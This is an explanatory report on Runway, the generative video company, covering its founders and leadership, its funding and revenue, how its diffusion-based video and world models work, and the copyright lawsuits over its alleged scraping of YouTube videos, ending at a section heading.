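# The leadership of Runway, the generative video company

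## Who founded Runway, who runs it now and who funds it?

Runway is a New York company that builds AI models for making video and sells access to them. Its best-known products are generative video models, which produce new video from a text prompt, an image or existing footage. These models learn from training data, which is the images, videos and text that their developers give them. In December 2025 Runway added world models, AI systems that predict how an environment will change, including in response to a user's or robot's actions.

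Runway groups its products into three platforms on its homepage, *Building Real-World Intelligence*. Runway Creative is an online workspace for generating and editing video, images and audio, which Runway says has more than 60 million users. Runway Dev sells programmers access to models from Runway and other labs, which they can build into their own software. Runway Robotics offers simulations in which robot makers can test control software and produce artificial data. Individual users pay up to $76 a month for subscriptions, according to the market-research firm Sacra, while some of the largest customers license the models directly.

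### The founders and ITP

Cristóbal Valenzuela grew up in Santiago, Chile, and made home videos as a teenager. He paid for his education by building websites and shooting promotional videos, according to NYU Tisch's profile *Cristóbal Valenzuela*. He earned a degree in economics and business management at Adolfo Ibáñez University and began a master's in arts and design in 2012. He then taught design at the university, where he started looking into how artists could use AI algorithms. That interest led him to New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program (ITP).

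He met his two co-founders there: Alejandro Matamala Ortiz, a designer and fellow Chilean, and Anastasis Germanidis, a Greek computer scientist. In a Fortune profile, *As OpenAI targets Hollywood with Sora, Runway's CEO is waiting*, Robison (2024) described the three as immigrants with backgrounds in film, computer science, design and econometrics who were happier discussing the history of cinema than the details of share ownership.

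ITP is a two-year master's program in NYU's Tisch School of the Arts. Its students, many of whom arrive with no engineering training, learn programming, electronics and interactive design mostly by making things. For his thesis project, Valenzuela built a tool that let artists run machine-learning models without writing the code themselves, and the three classmates turned it into a company.

Runway's three founders started the company in 2018, the year they graduated. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, also gives 2018 as the founding date. Some writers count from 2016, when the founders entered the program and met.

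Sacra describes Runway's first product as a research-minded "app store" of machine-learning models. The founders noticed that filmmakers were using it mainly for tedious jobs such as rotoscoping (tracing a moving figure frame by frame to separate it from its background) and in-painting (filling the hole left when an editor removes something from a shot). They then rebuilt the business around video.

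Valenzuela has since treated this sort of change as a principle. At a 2026 founders' event, described in NYU's *Inside the Leslie Founders Roundtable with Cristobal Valenzuela, Founder of Runway* (2026), he argued that founders set goals that are too rigid, and that Runway had worked within boundaries instead of towards fixed endpoints. His example of a boundary was generating synthetic data to help machines understand the world. That boundary is wide enough to include both a film tool and a robot simulator, though a founder looking back after eight years can always define the boundary to fit what the company became.

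### Who holds which job

For most of Runway's history, Valenzuela was chief executive, Germanidis was chief technology officer and Matamala Ortiz was chief design officer. Germanidis was still chief technology officer in July 2025, when Garfinkle (2025) interviewed him and Valenzuela for *Runway's AI transformed films* in Fortune.

That changed on February 26, 2026. In Runway's *New Leaders to Support Our Next Phase of Growth* (2026), the company made Germanidis co-CEO beside Valenzuela. It credited him with driving its research and said that the new title "simply formalizes a structure that already existed." Four other people moved up the same day:

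- Kamil Sindi became chief technology officer.
- Michelle Kwon became chief operating officer.
- Anna Chalon became chief people officer.
- Jamie Umpherson became chief creative officer.

The public record partly supports the company's account of the co-CEO title. Germanidis has set out Runway's long-term direction under his own name since at least December 2023, when he announced its research on world models in *Introducing General World Models* (Germanidis, 2023). Outsiders cannot check whether he also shared authority over money, hiring and sales before 2026. Since the change, he has spoken for the business as well as its research, announcing revenue growth in May and explaining the company's strategy in an August interview with JDN, *Anastasis Germanidis (Runway)* (2026).

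Sacra lists having two chief executives among Runway's risks because differing priorities could slow decisions at a bad moment. It gives no example of this happening at Runway, so the concern is about shared leadership in general. Both men were still chief executives in the autumn of 2026.

Matamala Ortiz's present title is less certain, and Runway did not mention him in the February announcement. He was chief design officer in November 2025, when Chile's national branding organization interviewed him for Marca Chile's *Alejandro Matamala, from Runway* (2025), and Copenhagen TV Festival's speaker profile, *Alejandro Matamala Ortiz*, gives the same title. NeuronFeed's directory entry, *Alejandro Matamala*, lists him as chief innovation officer, formerly chief design officer, now leading Runway Labs, an internal group that develops experimental products. The detail about Runway Labs is specific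 enough to take seriously, but the entry also lists him as chief operating officer, which is Kwon's job, so it is weak evidence. Chief design officer is the better-supported title, though a move to innovation is quite possible.

Outside recognition has gone mostly to Valenzuela. In 2023 TIME put him on TIME100 AI, its list of influential people in AI. PrometheusRoot's *Cristóbal Valenzuela* also records the listing. That entry does not include his co-founders, Germanidis and Matamala Ortiz, but TIME pictured all three when it named Runway to its list of influential companies the same year. NYU Tisch credits Valenzuela with a different TIME list, TIME100 Next, and does not mention TIME100 AI.

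### The money

Runway has raised about $860 million in seven rounds. The early amounts come from Latka, a database of software companies, and DefiLlama's *Runway ML* gives a valuation for 2022. The venture firm Felicis led the Series C that year, according to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography of Valenzuela. General Atlantic, a private equity firm, led both large rounds that followed, in 2025 and 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised Runway on the 2026 round, confirmed its date, size and lead investor.

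| Date | Round | Amount | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Seed | $2 million | – | Latka |
| December 2020 | Series A | $8.5 million | – | Latka |
| 2021 | Series B | about $35 million | – | implied by the total from Latka |
| December 2022 | Series C | $50 million | $500 million | DefiLlama |
| 2023 | Series C extension | $141 million | $1.5 billion | Robison |
| April 2025 | Series D | $308 million | just over $3 billion | Sacra |
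| February 2026 | Series E | $315 million | $5.3 billion | Sacra |

Some of these figures are uncertain. DefiLlama puts the Series B at $39.5 million and the Series D valuation at $3.55 billion, while CryptoRank's *Gen AI Video Startup Runway Raises $315M Led By General Atlantic* puts the Series D valuation at $3.3 billion. Bloomberg's *AI Video Startup Runway Valued at $5.3 Billion With New Funding* (2026) attributes that year's $5.3 billion valuation to an unnamed person familiar with the deal.

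Sacra also puts the total raised at about $1.05 billion, which looks like a mistake. Robison reported that Runway had raised $238 million by March 2024, and the two General Atlantic rounds bring that to $861 million. No known round accounts for the difference. Runway doesn't seem to have raised another round since the Series E, which DefiLlama still listed as its most recent on November 13, 2026.

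The valuation has risen with every priced round, but less smoothly than the table suggests. Palazzolo reported in *Runway, an AI Video Startup, in Talks With General Atlantic* (The Information) that Runway was in talks in 2024 to raise $450 million at a valuation of about $4 billion. The round General Atlantic led in April 2025 raised about a third less, at a lower valuation. Meta also approached Runway in 2025 about buying it, according to press reports that Garfinkle cites, but the company stayed independent.

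### What the investors want from it

Nvidia has backed Runway since at least 2023 and also supplies the hardware Runway depends on. Runway has contracted with the cloud company CoreWeave to run its next models on Nvidia's GB300 systems. According to Sacra, it moved its video model Gen-4.5 from an older generation of Nvidia chips to the newer Vera Rubin in one day. Some of Nvidia's investment therefore probably returns to it as chip sales. World models strengthen the tie because they have to generate images continuously while in use, and because they can be used to test robots, a market where Nvidia already sells simulation software. Still, Nvidia has invested in many AI companies that use its chips, so its stake shows that Runway's plans suit Nvidia but is weak evidence that Nvidia expects Runway to beat its rivals.

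The other corporate investors have mixed interests too. AMD, Nvidia's competitor in AI chips, joined the Series E through its venture arm. Seven months later it agreed to pay $8.2 billion for World Labs, which competes with Runway in developing world models. Google, which invested in 2023, makes Veo, a video model that competes with Runway's own but that Runway also offers to its customers. Adobe, a potential rival because its Premiere is a standard video-editing program, has signed a multi-year partnership that gives it early access to new Runway models for its own products. Its venture arm also invested in the Series E.

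All this fits a strategy of staying independent while selling through and buying from much larger companies. That strategy leaves Runway exposed if one of them stops working with it. Most of the remaining money comes from financial investors, including Fidelity, AllianceBernstein and Mirae Asset, who will eventually want to sell their shares. *Runway ARR 突破 2 亿美元*, a September 2026 article on the Chinese business site TMTPost, describes Runway as a plausible candidate for a stock-market listing in late 2026 or 2027.

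### Revenue

Runway is a private company and publishes no accounts, but it occasionally releases its annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is its current subscription and contract income expressed as a yearly rate. ARR does not measure profit or the money received over a year.

Runway itself has said little about its revenue. It told Robison that ARR had grown 24-fold during 2023 but didn't give the starting figure, so the multiple is nearly useless. On May 8, 2026, Germanidis wrote on X that Runway had added more than $40 million of ARR since the start of April, the fastest growth in its history. On September 8, the company disclosed that ARR had passed $200 million, TMTPost reported the next day.

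Sacra estimates that Runway's annual recurring revenue (ARR) was $96 million at the end of 2025, up 37% in a year, and reached $100 million in April 2026 and $200 million in August. Runway had reportedly aimed for $300 million by the end of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *World model startup Runway closes $315M funding round* (2026). If Sacra's estimate is right, the company reached about a third of its target, and General Atlantic and the others still invested two months later at a valuation of roughly 53 times ARR. Such estimates can be loose, though. Latka lists revenue of only $28 million, with no clear date.

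Growth in 2026 was fast by any of these measures, though probably less steady than the headline number implies. If Runway began April with about $100 million of ARR, Germanidis's post implies that it reached about $140 million five weeks later, in early May. The next $60 million took about three months or more. TMTPost extrapolated from the early pace to get well over $150 million of new ARR between April and September, which is hard to reconcile with Runway starting at $100 million and having just passed $200 million.

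The increase comes increasingly from demand by large companies that make advertising and marketing material. Sacra names Amazon, Microsoft and the insurer Allstate among the customers. Runway reported net revenue retention above 300% in August, meaning that its customers from a year earlier, including those who had since left, were paying more than three times as much in total.

TMTPost has questioned whether Runway's valuation is too high by comparing it with HeyGen, which makes videos with AI-generated presenters. HeyGen said in June 2026 that it too had passed $200 million of ARR, having raised only about $74 million. The comparison is imperfect because Runway is also paying for research into world models whose main markets have yet to develop. Germanidis, while still chief technology officer, told The Information that generating video in real time for robotics and games would eventually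 bring in far more revenue than footage for films. In August 2026 he told JDN that storytelling was still the core of the company. Runway did not break down its $200 million of ARR by line of business, so outsiders cannot tell how much, if any, comes from robotics and games.

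## What has Runway built, and how do its models work?

Runway's film tools and robot software are both based on a technique called diffusion. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and generates an image or video by starting with noise and removing it step by step.

### Diffusion, and how it became affordable

Training begins with a real picture. A program mixes in a little random noise at each step, often for about a thousand steps, until only noise remains. A fixed formula sets how much noise each step adds, so this half involves no learning. The neural network then receives the noisy picture from a random step, along with the step number, and predicts the noise in it. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖², where ε is the noise that was mixed in, xₜ is the noisy picture at step t, and ε̂(xₜ, t) is the network's prediction.

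After training, the network can start from pure noise. It predicts the noise, the program subtracts part of that prediction, and the two steps repeat until a clean picture emerges. A text prompt, fed in at every step, guides what the picture shows.

Running diffusion on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) wrote in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that training the strongest models of the time took 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 chip. Much of that computation went into detail too fine for people to notice. To avoid this, they first trained a separate compressor. Its encoder turns a picture into a small grid of numbers, called its latent representation, and its decoder turns the grid back into a picture. Diffusion then runs entirely on the small grid, and the decoder runs once at the end.

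The encoder that Runway later used for video shrinks each side of a frame by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per position, so a frame of 448 × 256 pixels goes from 344,064 numbers to 7,168. When Rombach and colleagues tested filling holes in images, diffusion on compressed images was at least 2.7 times faster than pixel-based diffusion and produced better images. But shrinking each side by a factor of 32 lost detail that the decoder could not recover.

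### Stable Diffusion and the dispute over version 1.5

Latent diffusion is the research behind Stable Diffusion, the text-to-image model that the London company Stability AI launched in August 2022. Runway contributed to this research mainly through one researcher, Patrick Esser. Runway lists him as its researcher on the latent diffusion paper, alongside four university authors. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Esser and Robin Rombach, of LMU Munich, with leading the work on Stable Diffusion itself. Stability AI contributed computing power and help from some of its staff.

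In October 2022 Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Stability asked the site to remove it, calling the release a leak of Stability's intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, posted the request publicly in the thread *Report : Legal issue(s)* and invited both companies to respond there. Valenzuela replied that the model continued the published latent diffusion research, that it had an open licence, and that Runway had not breached anything. He also thanked Stability for "the compute donation to retrain the original model." Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request.

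Valenzuela called the computing power a donation, which implied that Stability had no claim to ownership. The licence supported his position because it let anyone distribute modified versions of the model. A private agreement between the companies could still have restricted Runway, and the fact that Stability backed down doesn't show whether one existed. Valenzuela was less justified in describing the original research as work "that we created and published", since four of its five authors were at universities.

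### Gen-1: restyling existing footage

Four months later Runway announced Gen-1, which changes the look of a video while keeping its shapes and movement. Esser, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Structure and Content-Guided Video Synthesis with Diffusion Models*, explain how it works; Germanidis is a co-author. They divide a video into structure, meaning the shapes, positions and movement of things in it, and content, meaning colours, styles, lighting and what the things are. One of their examples starts with a clip of a man facing the camera and the prompt "pencil sketch of a man looking at the camera." The clip goes through the system like this:

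1. A depth-estimation model called MiDaS estimates how far away each part of every frame is. The resulting depth maps preserve the man's outline and movement but drop colour and most texture.
2. Gen-1 blurs the depth maps by an amount that the user can set, from none to seven rounds. More blur leaves more freedom to alter his shape.
3. CLIP, a model that represents text and images as comparable lists of numbers (embeddings), converts the prompt into such a list. Another model translates this into the embedding that a picture matching the prompt might have.
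4. Diffusion starts from noise. At every step the network receives the depth maps stacked on the noisy frames, because depth belongs to particular places in the picture. The embedding enters through a mechanism called cross-attention, which can carry "pencil sketch" to any part of the frame.
5. The decoder turns each cleaned latent frame into a visible one.

Runway had no videos paired with edited versions to train on, so it took both the depth maps and the embedding from the same clip and trained the network to rebuild the clip from them. To edit a clip, the model keeps the depth maps and uses a different embedding. Runway acknowledges that the method struggles with edits that change an object's shape a lot, because depth maps reveal silhouettes.

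An image model that handled each frame separately would produce flicker. Esser and colleagues took a pretrained image network and added layers that connect frames across time, then trained it on images and videos together. Single images bypass the added layers. The same network can therefore treat a clip either as unrelated pictures or as a sequence, and Gen-1 uses the difference to control smoothness. At each denoising step it computes

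**prediction = I(∅) + ωₜ [V(∅) − I(∅)] + ω [V(c) − V(∅)]**

Here, I is the network's prediction when it treats frames as separate images, V is its prediction when it treats them as video, c is the content embedding, and ∅ means no content embedding. Every term uses the depth maps. Raising ωₜ pushes the result away from frame-by-frame generation, and raising ω pushes it towards the prompt. At ωₜ = 1 the image terms cancel, leaving the guidance method ordinary diffusion models use.

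In the clip of the man, a setting of 0.5 gave the sketch a hand-drawn look that varied from frame to frame, while 1.5 made it smoother. Across the test set, raising the setting from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the similarity between neighbouring frames from 0.924 to 0.972 and lowered the match with the prompt from 0.282 to 0.275.

Runway trained Gen-1 on 240 million images and 6.4 million video clips, whose sources the paper does not name. To test it, the researchers took 35 editing prompts and asked five people per prompt which of two videos better matched the requested edit. The majority favoured Gen-1 for 88% of prompts when the other video came from Text2Live, a rival editing method, and for 74% when it came from a version of Stable Diffusion that used depth information but handled each frame separately. Text2Live also needed about ten hours to prepare a clip that Gen-1 could process in roughly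 a minute.

Those are convincing wins, even though 35 prompts leave a margin of error of around 15 percentage points on the 74%. The evidence that depth conditioning helps is weaker, because Gen-1 beat versions of Runway's own video model without it on only 65% and 68% of prompts, which is close to what chance could produce. Viewers were also asked about fidelity to the prompt, so the results are little evidence of whether they found the videos realistic.

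### Gen-2 to Gen-4.5

Gen-2, released in 2023, no longer needed source footage and could make a clip from text alone. Runway's *Evaluating Recognition of AI-Generated Content* describes the output of that period as choppy, pixelated clips a few seconds long that took several minutes to generate.

In February 2024 OpenAI showed Sora, a model that could produce clips up to a minute long and looked well ahead of anything Runway sold. In June Runway announced Gen-3 Alpha, which had finer detail and more natural movement and was trained on new infrastructure meant for larger models. Staff have recalled responding to Sora in about 60 days, but the two announcements were four months apart, so that figure can only describe part of the effort, perhaps the last stage.

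Runway released Gen-4 in March 2025. It let users supply reference images to keep a character, object or location looking the same from shot to shot. Films need this consistency, and earlier models handled it badly.

Gen-4.5, released in December 2025, improved movement and followed prompts more closely. Runway (2025) presented it as the world's top-rated video model, with 1,247 points on a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two clips people prefer. Jungco (2025) reported that Gen-4.5 had beaten Google's and OpenAI's models on an independent benchmark.

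Gen-4.5 took that lead a year ago and has probably lost it since, though its exact current rank is unclear. Competitors have kept releasing models, many of which Runway now sells. Between mid-September and November 20, 2026, Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* listed additions including ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 Flash and Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash for video, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 for images, but no new base video model from Runway. The company has kept developing more specialised tools, such as Aleph 2, which applies a change made in one frame to up to 30 seconds of footage, according to Cloudflare's *RunwayML Aleph 2*.

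Selling rivals' models protects Runway when a rival has the best one, because customers can switch models without leaving the platform. But some of Runway's fast revenue growth in 2026 may have come from reselling those models, and Runway presumably keeps a smaller share of that revenue.

### From video to world models

A world model has to respond to the user while it runs, whereas a conventional video model takes a prompt and returns a finished clip. Germanidis told JDN that the two share a technical foundation and that interactivity is the main difference. Runway made GWM-1, its first family of world models, by adapting Gen-4.5 to generate one frame at a time, with each frame depending on the earlier ones and on what the user does.

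Runway released GWM-1 in December 2025 in three versions. GWM Worlds produces places to explore, GWM Avatars produces characters that hold conversations, and GWM Robotics predicts what a robot's camera would see after a given movement. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Runway trained each version further on data from its own domain. The robotics version powers the simulations in Runway Robotics, where customers can test a policy (the program that chooses a robot's actions) before risking a physical robot.

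Speed is the main constraint. To generate video in real time at 24 frames a second, a model has about 42 milliseconds to make each frame. Runway Characters, a talking-avatar system described in a July 2026 paper, takes 37 milliseconds, according to Runway's *Research Papers*. GWM Worlds 2, a research preview from September 2026, also runs at 24 frames a second, in 720p. It adds generated sound, and users can change the scene by typing what should happen as well as by moving the camera.

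#### Solaris

Solaris, which Runway announced on August 31, 2026, applies this approach to software. It generates the whole screen as video, including the response to each click, whereas an ordinary website runs on code written in advance. Germanidis, Matamala Ortiz and Umpherson all co-wrote the paper, *Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026).

In one demonstration, a shopper starts with a selfie inside a virtual clothing store and drags a pair of red shoes onto the picture. A language model interprets what the user wants and writes instructions for the scene, for example that dragging clothing onto the person means trying it on. The video model then generates each new frame from those instructions and the frames and mouse actions so far. When the shoes reach the person, the following frames show the shopper wearing them.

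The same action can do different things depending on the instructions. For example, the same drag on an X-ray of a hand can zoom in on the wrist or measure the hand.

Runway reached interactive speed by changing Gen-4.5 in three stages. It first trained the model to generate frames in order, then reduced the number of denoising steps from dozens to a few, and finally trained the faster model on its own output. A model trained only on clean frames accumulates errors in use because it builds each new frame on its own slightly flawed ones.

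Alaluf and colleagues compared Solaris with interfaces coded by Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic. They showed 250 people the results of 30 interactions. Participants thought Solaris followed the instruction better in 62% of comparisons, against 25% for the coded version, and behaved more naturally in 72%, against 21%. But the test suited Solaris. One request was for the camera to pan from a lighthouse balcony down to the waves, which is more a film shot than a use of software. The study also didn't test whether anyone could complete a purchase. The paper lists unsolved problems that a real shop would run into: keeping text stable, avoiding convincing but wrong answers, sustaining long sessions and supporting screen readers.

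#### Praxis-1

Praxis-1 controls a robot. It is a "world action model", which predicts upcoming video frames and the robot's movements together. Runway announced it in September 2026 and released it on November 11 with open weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt it. The licence permits commercial use.

Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, an Nvidia benchmark. The closest competitor that Runway lists, FLUX 3 Action, scored 42.9%, a difference that could be due to chance if both models had the same number of attempts. Runway claims only that Praxis-1 outperforms other world action models and open-weight vision-language-action models, the more common type, so a closed model of that type could score higher.

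The release also serves Runway's business by giving robot makers a reason to adopt its technology before they have much to spend. It works on Nvidia hardware, from data-center chips to the small computers inside robots. Runway argues that open American models would strengthen US leadership in robotics.

### Is video a better teacher than text?

Germanidis begins his case for world models by arguing that language models are limited by human descriptions of the world, because they learn from text. He argues that video is less biased evidence. A recording of a glass falling off a table contains the motion whether or not anyone could describe it.

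Video can fairly be called less biased than text, but people still choose what to film and how to stage, cut and animate it. Cameras also don't record weight, force or touch. Text still seems useful, since Runway's own Solaris depends on a language model to determine what an action should mean.

The best support for the argument comes from robotics. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) compares a model that first learned from web video with one that first learned from recordings of remotely operated robots. After further training, the first placed objects an average of 16.1 cm from the target and the second 16.0 cm. If that result holds more widely, robot makers can replace much of their scarcest data with web video, which is abundant. However, Runway did not test whether video works better than text there, and 16 cm is a large error for many tasks.

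Generated video can look right and still get the physics wrong. Diffusion training rewards a model for matching its examples, but the formula doesn't require a dropped object to accelerate correctly. Runway found that fewer than 10% of 1,000 people could tell five-second Gen-4.5 clips from real ones, but viewers may not notice a small physical error that would make a robot drop a box.

When Germanidis announced Runway's world-model research in December 2023, he acknowledged that Gen-2 was a very early and limited form of world model that had trouble with complex motion. But he argued that a model cannot make realistic video without picking up some understanding of physics, and that this understanding should deepen as models improve.

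Runway reports a 0.95 correlation between how robot policies perform inside its world model and how they perform in reality. This is a much better test than asking viewers, and it suggests that the simulator can tell good policies from bad ones. But the correlation could be this high even if the simulator made every policy look 20 points more successful than it is. O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, doubts that such models will work when unexpected contact between objects disrupts the predicted video. He also reports a result from Noble Machines, a Runway partner, whose robot learned to handle planks from 30 minutes of examples and then cleared a disordered pile in six tries out of ten. That is impressive for so little training, but not reliable enough for a warehouse.

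Runway also competes with Google, which has far more computing power and can pay for research from its other businesses. When JDN asked whether Runway was taking on too much, Germanidis said this was undeniably a risk and the company was trying to do things in the right order. He said it was concentrating on robotics and games and had not started on the life sciences, which it hopes to enter later. Reusing Gen-4.5 as the base for both GWM-1 and Solaris fits that plan, because Runway does not have to train a new model from scratch for each product.

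This is a sensible answer about focus, but it does little to reduce Google's advantage. Gen-4.5's lead in December 2025 showed that a much smaller company could beat Google at video for a while, but Runway has been catching up in interactive worlds. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 was generating explorable scenes in 720p at 24 frames a second in August 2025, four months before GWM-1 and more than a year before GWM Worlds 2.

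## What were Runway's models trained on, and was that lawful?

Runway has not disclosed what its video models were trained on, and no court has decided whether the training was lawful. The evidence strongly suggests that Runway downloaded YouTube videos in bulk without asking their creators. Creators have filed three lawsuits over those videos, and Runway faces two more over the images used to train Stable Diffusion, an image model it helped develop.

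### The leaked spreadsheet

On July 25, 2024, about a month after Runway announced Gen-3 Alpha, the technology news site 404 Media reported on an internal Runway spreadsheet that listed thousands of YouTube channels. Some belonged to companies such as Disney, Netflix and Sony, and others to individual YouTubers. The spreadsheet also linked to pirated films. A former employee told the reporter, Samantha Cole, that staff across the company had searched for good footage and that a crawler, a program that fetches files automatically, had then downloaded the videos on those channels. The employee said the crawler used proxies, computers that hide where a request comes from, so that Google would not block it.

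The spreadsheet is good evidence that Runway's staff picked out these channels as possible training data. The claim that Runway downloaded the videos depends on one unnamed person, whose account fits the spreadsheet well. Neither establishes which videos Runway kept after filtering and used to train Gen-3, as 404 Media acknowledged. If Runway did download thousands of channels, it very likely trained on at least some of them. The uncertainty about specific videos matters more to an individual creator, who has to show that Runway took his or her own work.

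In September 2025, The Atlantic published Alex Reisner's investigation of the YouTube videos in AI training datasets, which included a separate entry for Runway's Gen-3. David Vance Gardner, a YouTuber who sued Runway five months later, cites the investigation in his *Class Action Complaint* (2026) as suggesting that companies including Runway had scraped 15 million videos. That total covers datasets linked to many developers, so it is not an estimate of what Runway took. A video's presence in a dataset also doesn't prove that a particular company trained on it. The Gen-3 entry may be based on the same leaked list that 404 Media reported, in which case it makes that list easier to search but doesn't independently confirm it.

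Runway has said little about its training data. In 2024 it told TechCrunch that it used "curated, internal datasets." That describes who selected the data but not where it came from, and would fit a list of YouTube channels compiled by employees. According to Gardner, Valenzuela has refused to say which videos Runway used. When Gardner sued, Runway's spokespeople did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, whose report appears in iTiger's *YouTuber sues Runway AI in latest copyright class action over AI training*. A company facing lawsuits has reason to keep quiet, so Runway's silence is weak evidence either way. But Runway doesn't seem to have publicly denied 404 Media's account, which would have been easy to do if the account were wrong.

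Much more is known about Stable Diffusion's training data. Its developers trained the model on LAION, a public collection of billions of links to captioned images on the web. The main dispute in the lawsuits over the model is therefore about what the law allows.

### Was the copying fair use?

Training a model involves copying the training data, and copying a protected work without permission is normally infringement. The main defense in the United States is fair use. Judges weigh why the defendant used the work, what kind of work it was, how much the defendant took, and how the use affects the work's market. *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, identifies the critical question as whether a model helps people make new expression for a different purpose or substitutes for the works it was trained on.

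Runway has a reasonable argument about the purpose of its use, since a model that can generate a new car chase is not a copy of any one film. The effect on the market is harder for Runway to defend, because it sells video to advertisers and studios who might otherwise license footage or hire the people whose videos it allegedly used.

How Runway got the files could matter too. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later settled that case for $1.5 billion. The links to pirated films in Runway's spreadsheet could therefore cause it legal trouble even if a court finds the training itself lawful.

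Appeals courts have not yet settled whether training generative AI on copyrighted material is lawful. The Third Circuit ruled against a defunct legal research startup in a dispute over material from Westlaw, a legal database, but said explicitly that the case did not involve generative AI. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning in AI cases anyway.

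Runway has started to argue its side outside its own cases. In late October 2026 it asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York for permission to file a brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft on fair use, as PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) reports. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, took the same side, while law professors and some AI startups backed the authors and publishers suing OpenAI. Runway has a direct interest in the result because, although Stein's decision would not bind other judges, an appeal would go to the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind the New York court hearing one of Runway's own cases.

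#### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

In January 2023, three visual artists filed this proposed class action, a suit on behalf of a large group that a court has not yet approved as a class. Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* describes how they accused Stability AI, Midjourney and the online art community DeviantArt of using billions of scraped images without permission. The artists added Runway when they first amended their complaint, according to *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Runway's Motion to Dismiss*. The claims against Runway concern its part in training and distributing Stable Diffusion, not its video models.

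In August 2024, Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco let the artists pursue claims that Runway had infringed their copyrights and induced others to do so. He was ruling on the companies' requests to dismiss the case early, so he had to assume that the facts alleged were true. One theory he accepted as plausible is that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of the artists' work in some compressed form. If the artists proved that, each distribution of the model could count as infringement, which would be much worse for Runway than a finding about training alone.

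Orrick dismissed the artists' claims under section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which concerns removing copyright information such as an author's name. Those claims now look harder to revive because the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California's federal courts, rejected an attempt to broaden that section in September 2026, according to Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. The Second Circuit revived a DMCA case against OpenAI on December 4, according to the plaintiff, Raw Story (2026), but that court's decisions do not bind Orrick.

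On September 28, 2026, Orrick granted the artists' request for more time and set the hearing on class certification and summary judgment for September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, based on the evidence the two sides have gathered. Orrick is therefore unlikely to decide fair use until nearly five years after the artists sued.

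#### The Evox car photographs

Evox Productions, which photographs cars and licenses the pictures, sued Runway, Stability AI, DeviantArt and Hugging Face in a California federal court in July 2026. Evox says they used at least 100,000 of its photographs without permission to train image generators, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

On October 12, Runway, Stability AI and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss Evox's claims. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), they argued that the training was fair use, that Evox sued too late, and that the generated pictures copy only a photographic "look".

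The timing argument could be serious. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and Runway published its version of Stable Diffusion in October 2022, three years and nine months before the suit. But courts often count the three years from when the owner discovered the copying, or should have. A fair use defense is harder to win this early because it usually depends on evidence. The point about the "look" is sound, since copyright does not protect a style, but it does not address the claim that the companies copied the photographs to train on them.

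Evox has one practical advantage over the artists because it runs a licensing business and can point to a price the defendants could have paid.

### How did Runway get the videos?

The YouTube creators instead rely on section 1201 of the DMCA and accuse Runway of bypassing a technical measure that protected their videos. This kind of claim, known as an anti-circumvention claim, is about the bypassing itself, whatever the defendant does with the video afterwards. Fair use is therefore a much weaker defense, and in 2001 the Second Circuit declined to read a fair use exception into the section.

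YouTubers also have a practical reason to sue under the DMCA. The owner of an American work has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and few YouTubers register each upload. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright suits, points out that a DMCA claim needs no registration and still offers fixed damages.

#### What Gardner has to prove

Gardner first has to show that YouTube uses a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to his videos. The DMCA defines this as a measure that ordinarily requires people to apply some information or process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. He points out that YouTube streams videos without providing the underlying files, and that its controls stop ordinary users from downloading them. He also counts YouTube's terms of service as a technical measure, but that argument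 is weak because a contractual ban on scraping doesn't physically prevent it.

Other plaintiffs have more specifically identified YouTube's "rolling cipher". YouTube scrambles part of the web address of each video file. Code in its player unscrambles it with a formula that YouTube keeps changing, and downloading programs have to reproduce that calculation.

Gardner must then show that Runway got around the measure, and for this he relies on the former employee who spoke to 404 Media. But hiding a crawler behind proxies is not obviously the same as breaking an access control. Another creator's suit against Runway makes an allegation that fits the law better. It accuses the company of using a video-downloading program, according to Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Creator Sues AI Video Generator Over Video Scraping* (2026).

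The plaintiff also needs to show that Runway used his own videos. His complaint doesn't identify his channel or any of his videos, and he does not claim that they appear in the leaked spreadsheet. Runway's internal records could show whether it used them, but he can demand those records only if the case reaches discovery.

One of Gardner's supporting arguments is that YouTube lets outside companies train on a video only if its creator has opted in. But YouTube introduced that setting in December 2024, months after Runway released Gen-3, so creators could not have relied on it when they uploaded the videos used to train Gen-3. YouTube's ban on automated downloading is older than the setting. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, said in April 2024 that using YouTube videos to train a model like Sora would clearly break YouTube's terms. Google, which owns YouTube and has invested in Runway,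 is not a party to Gardner's case.

#### Access or copying?

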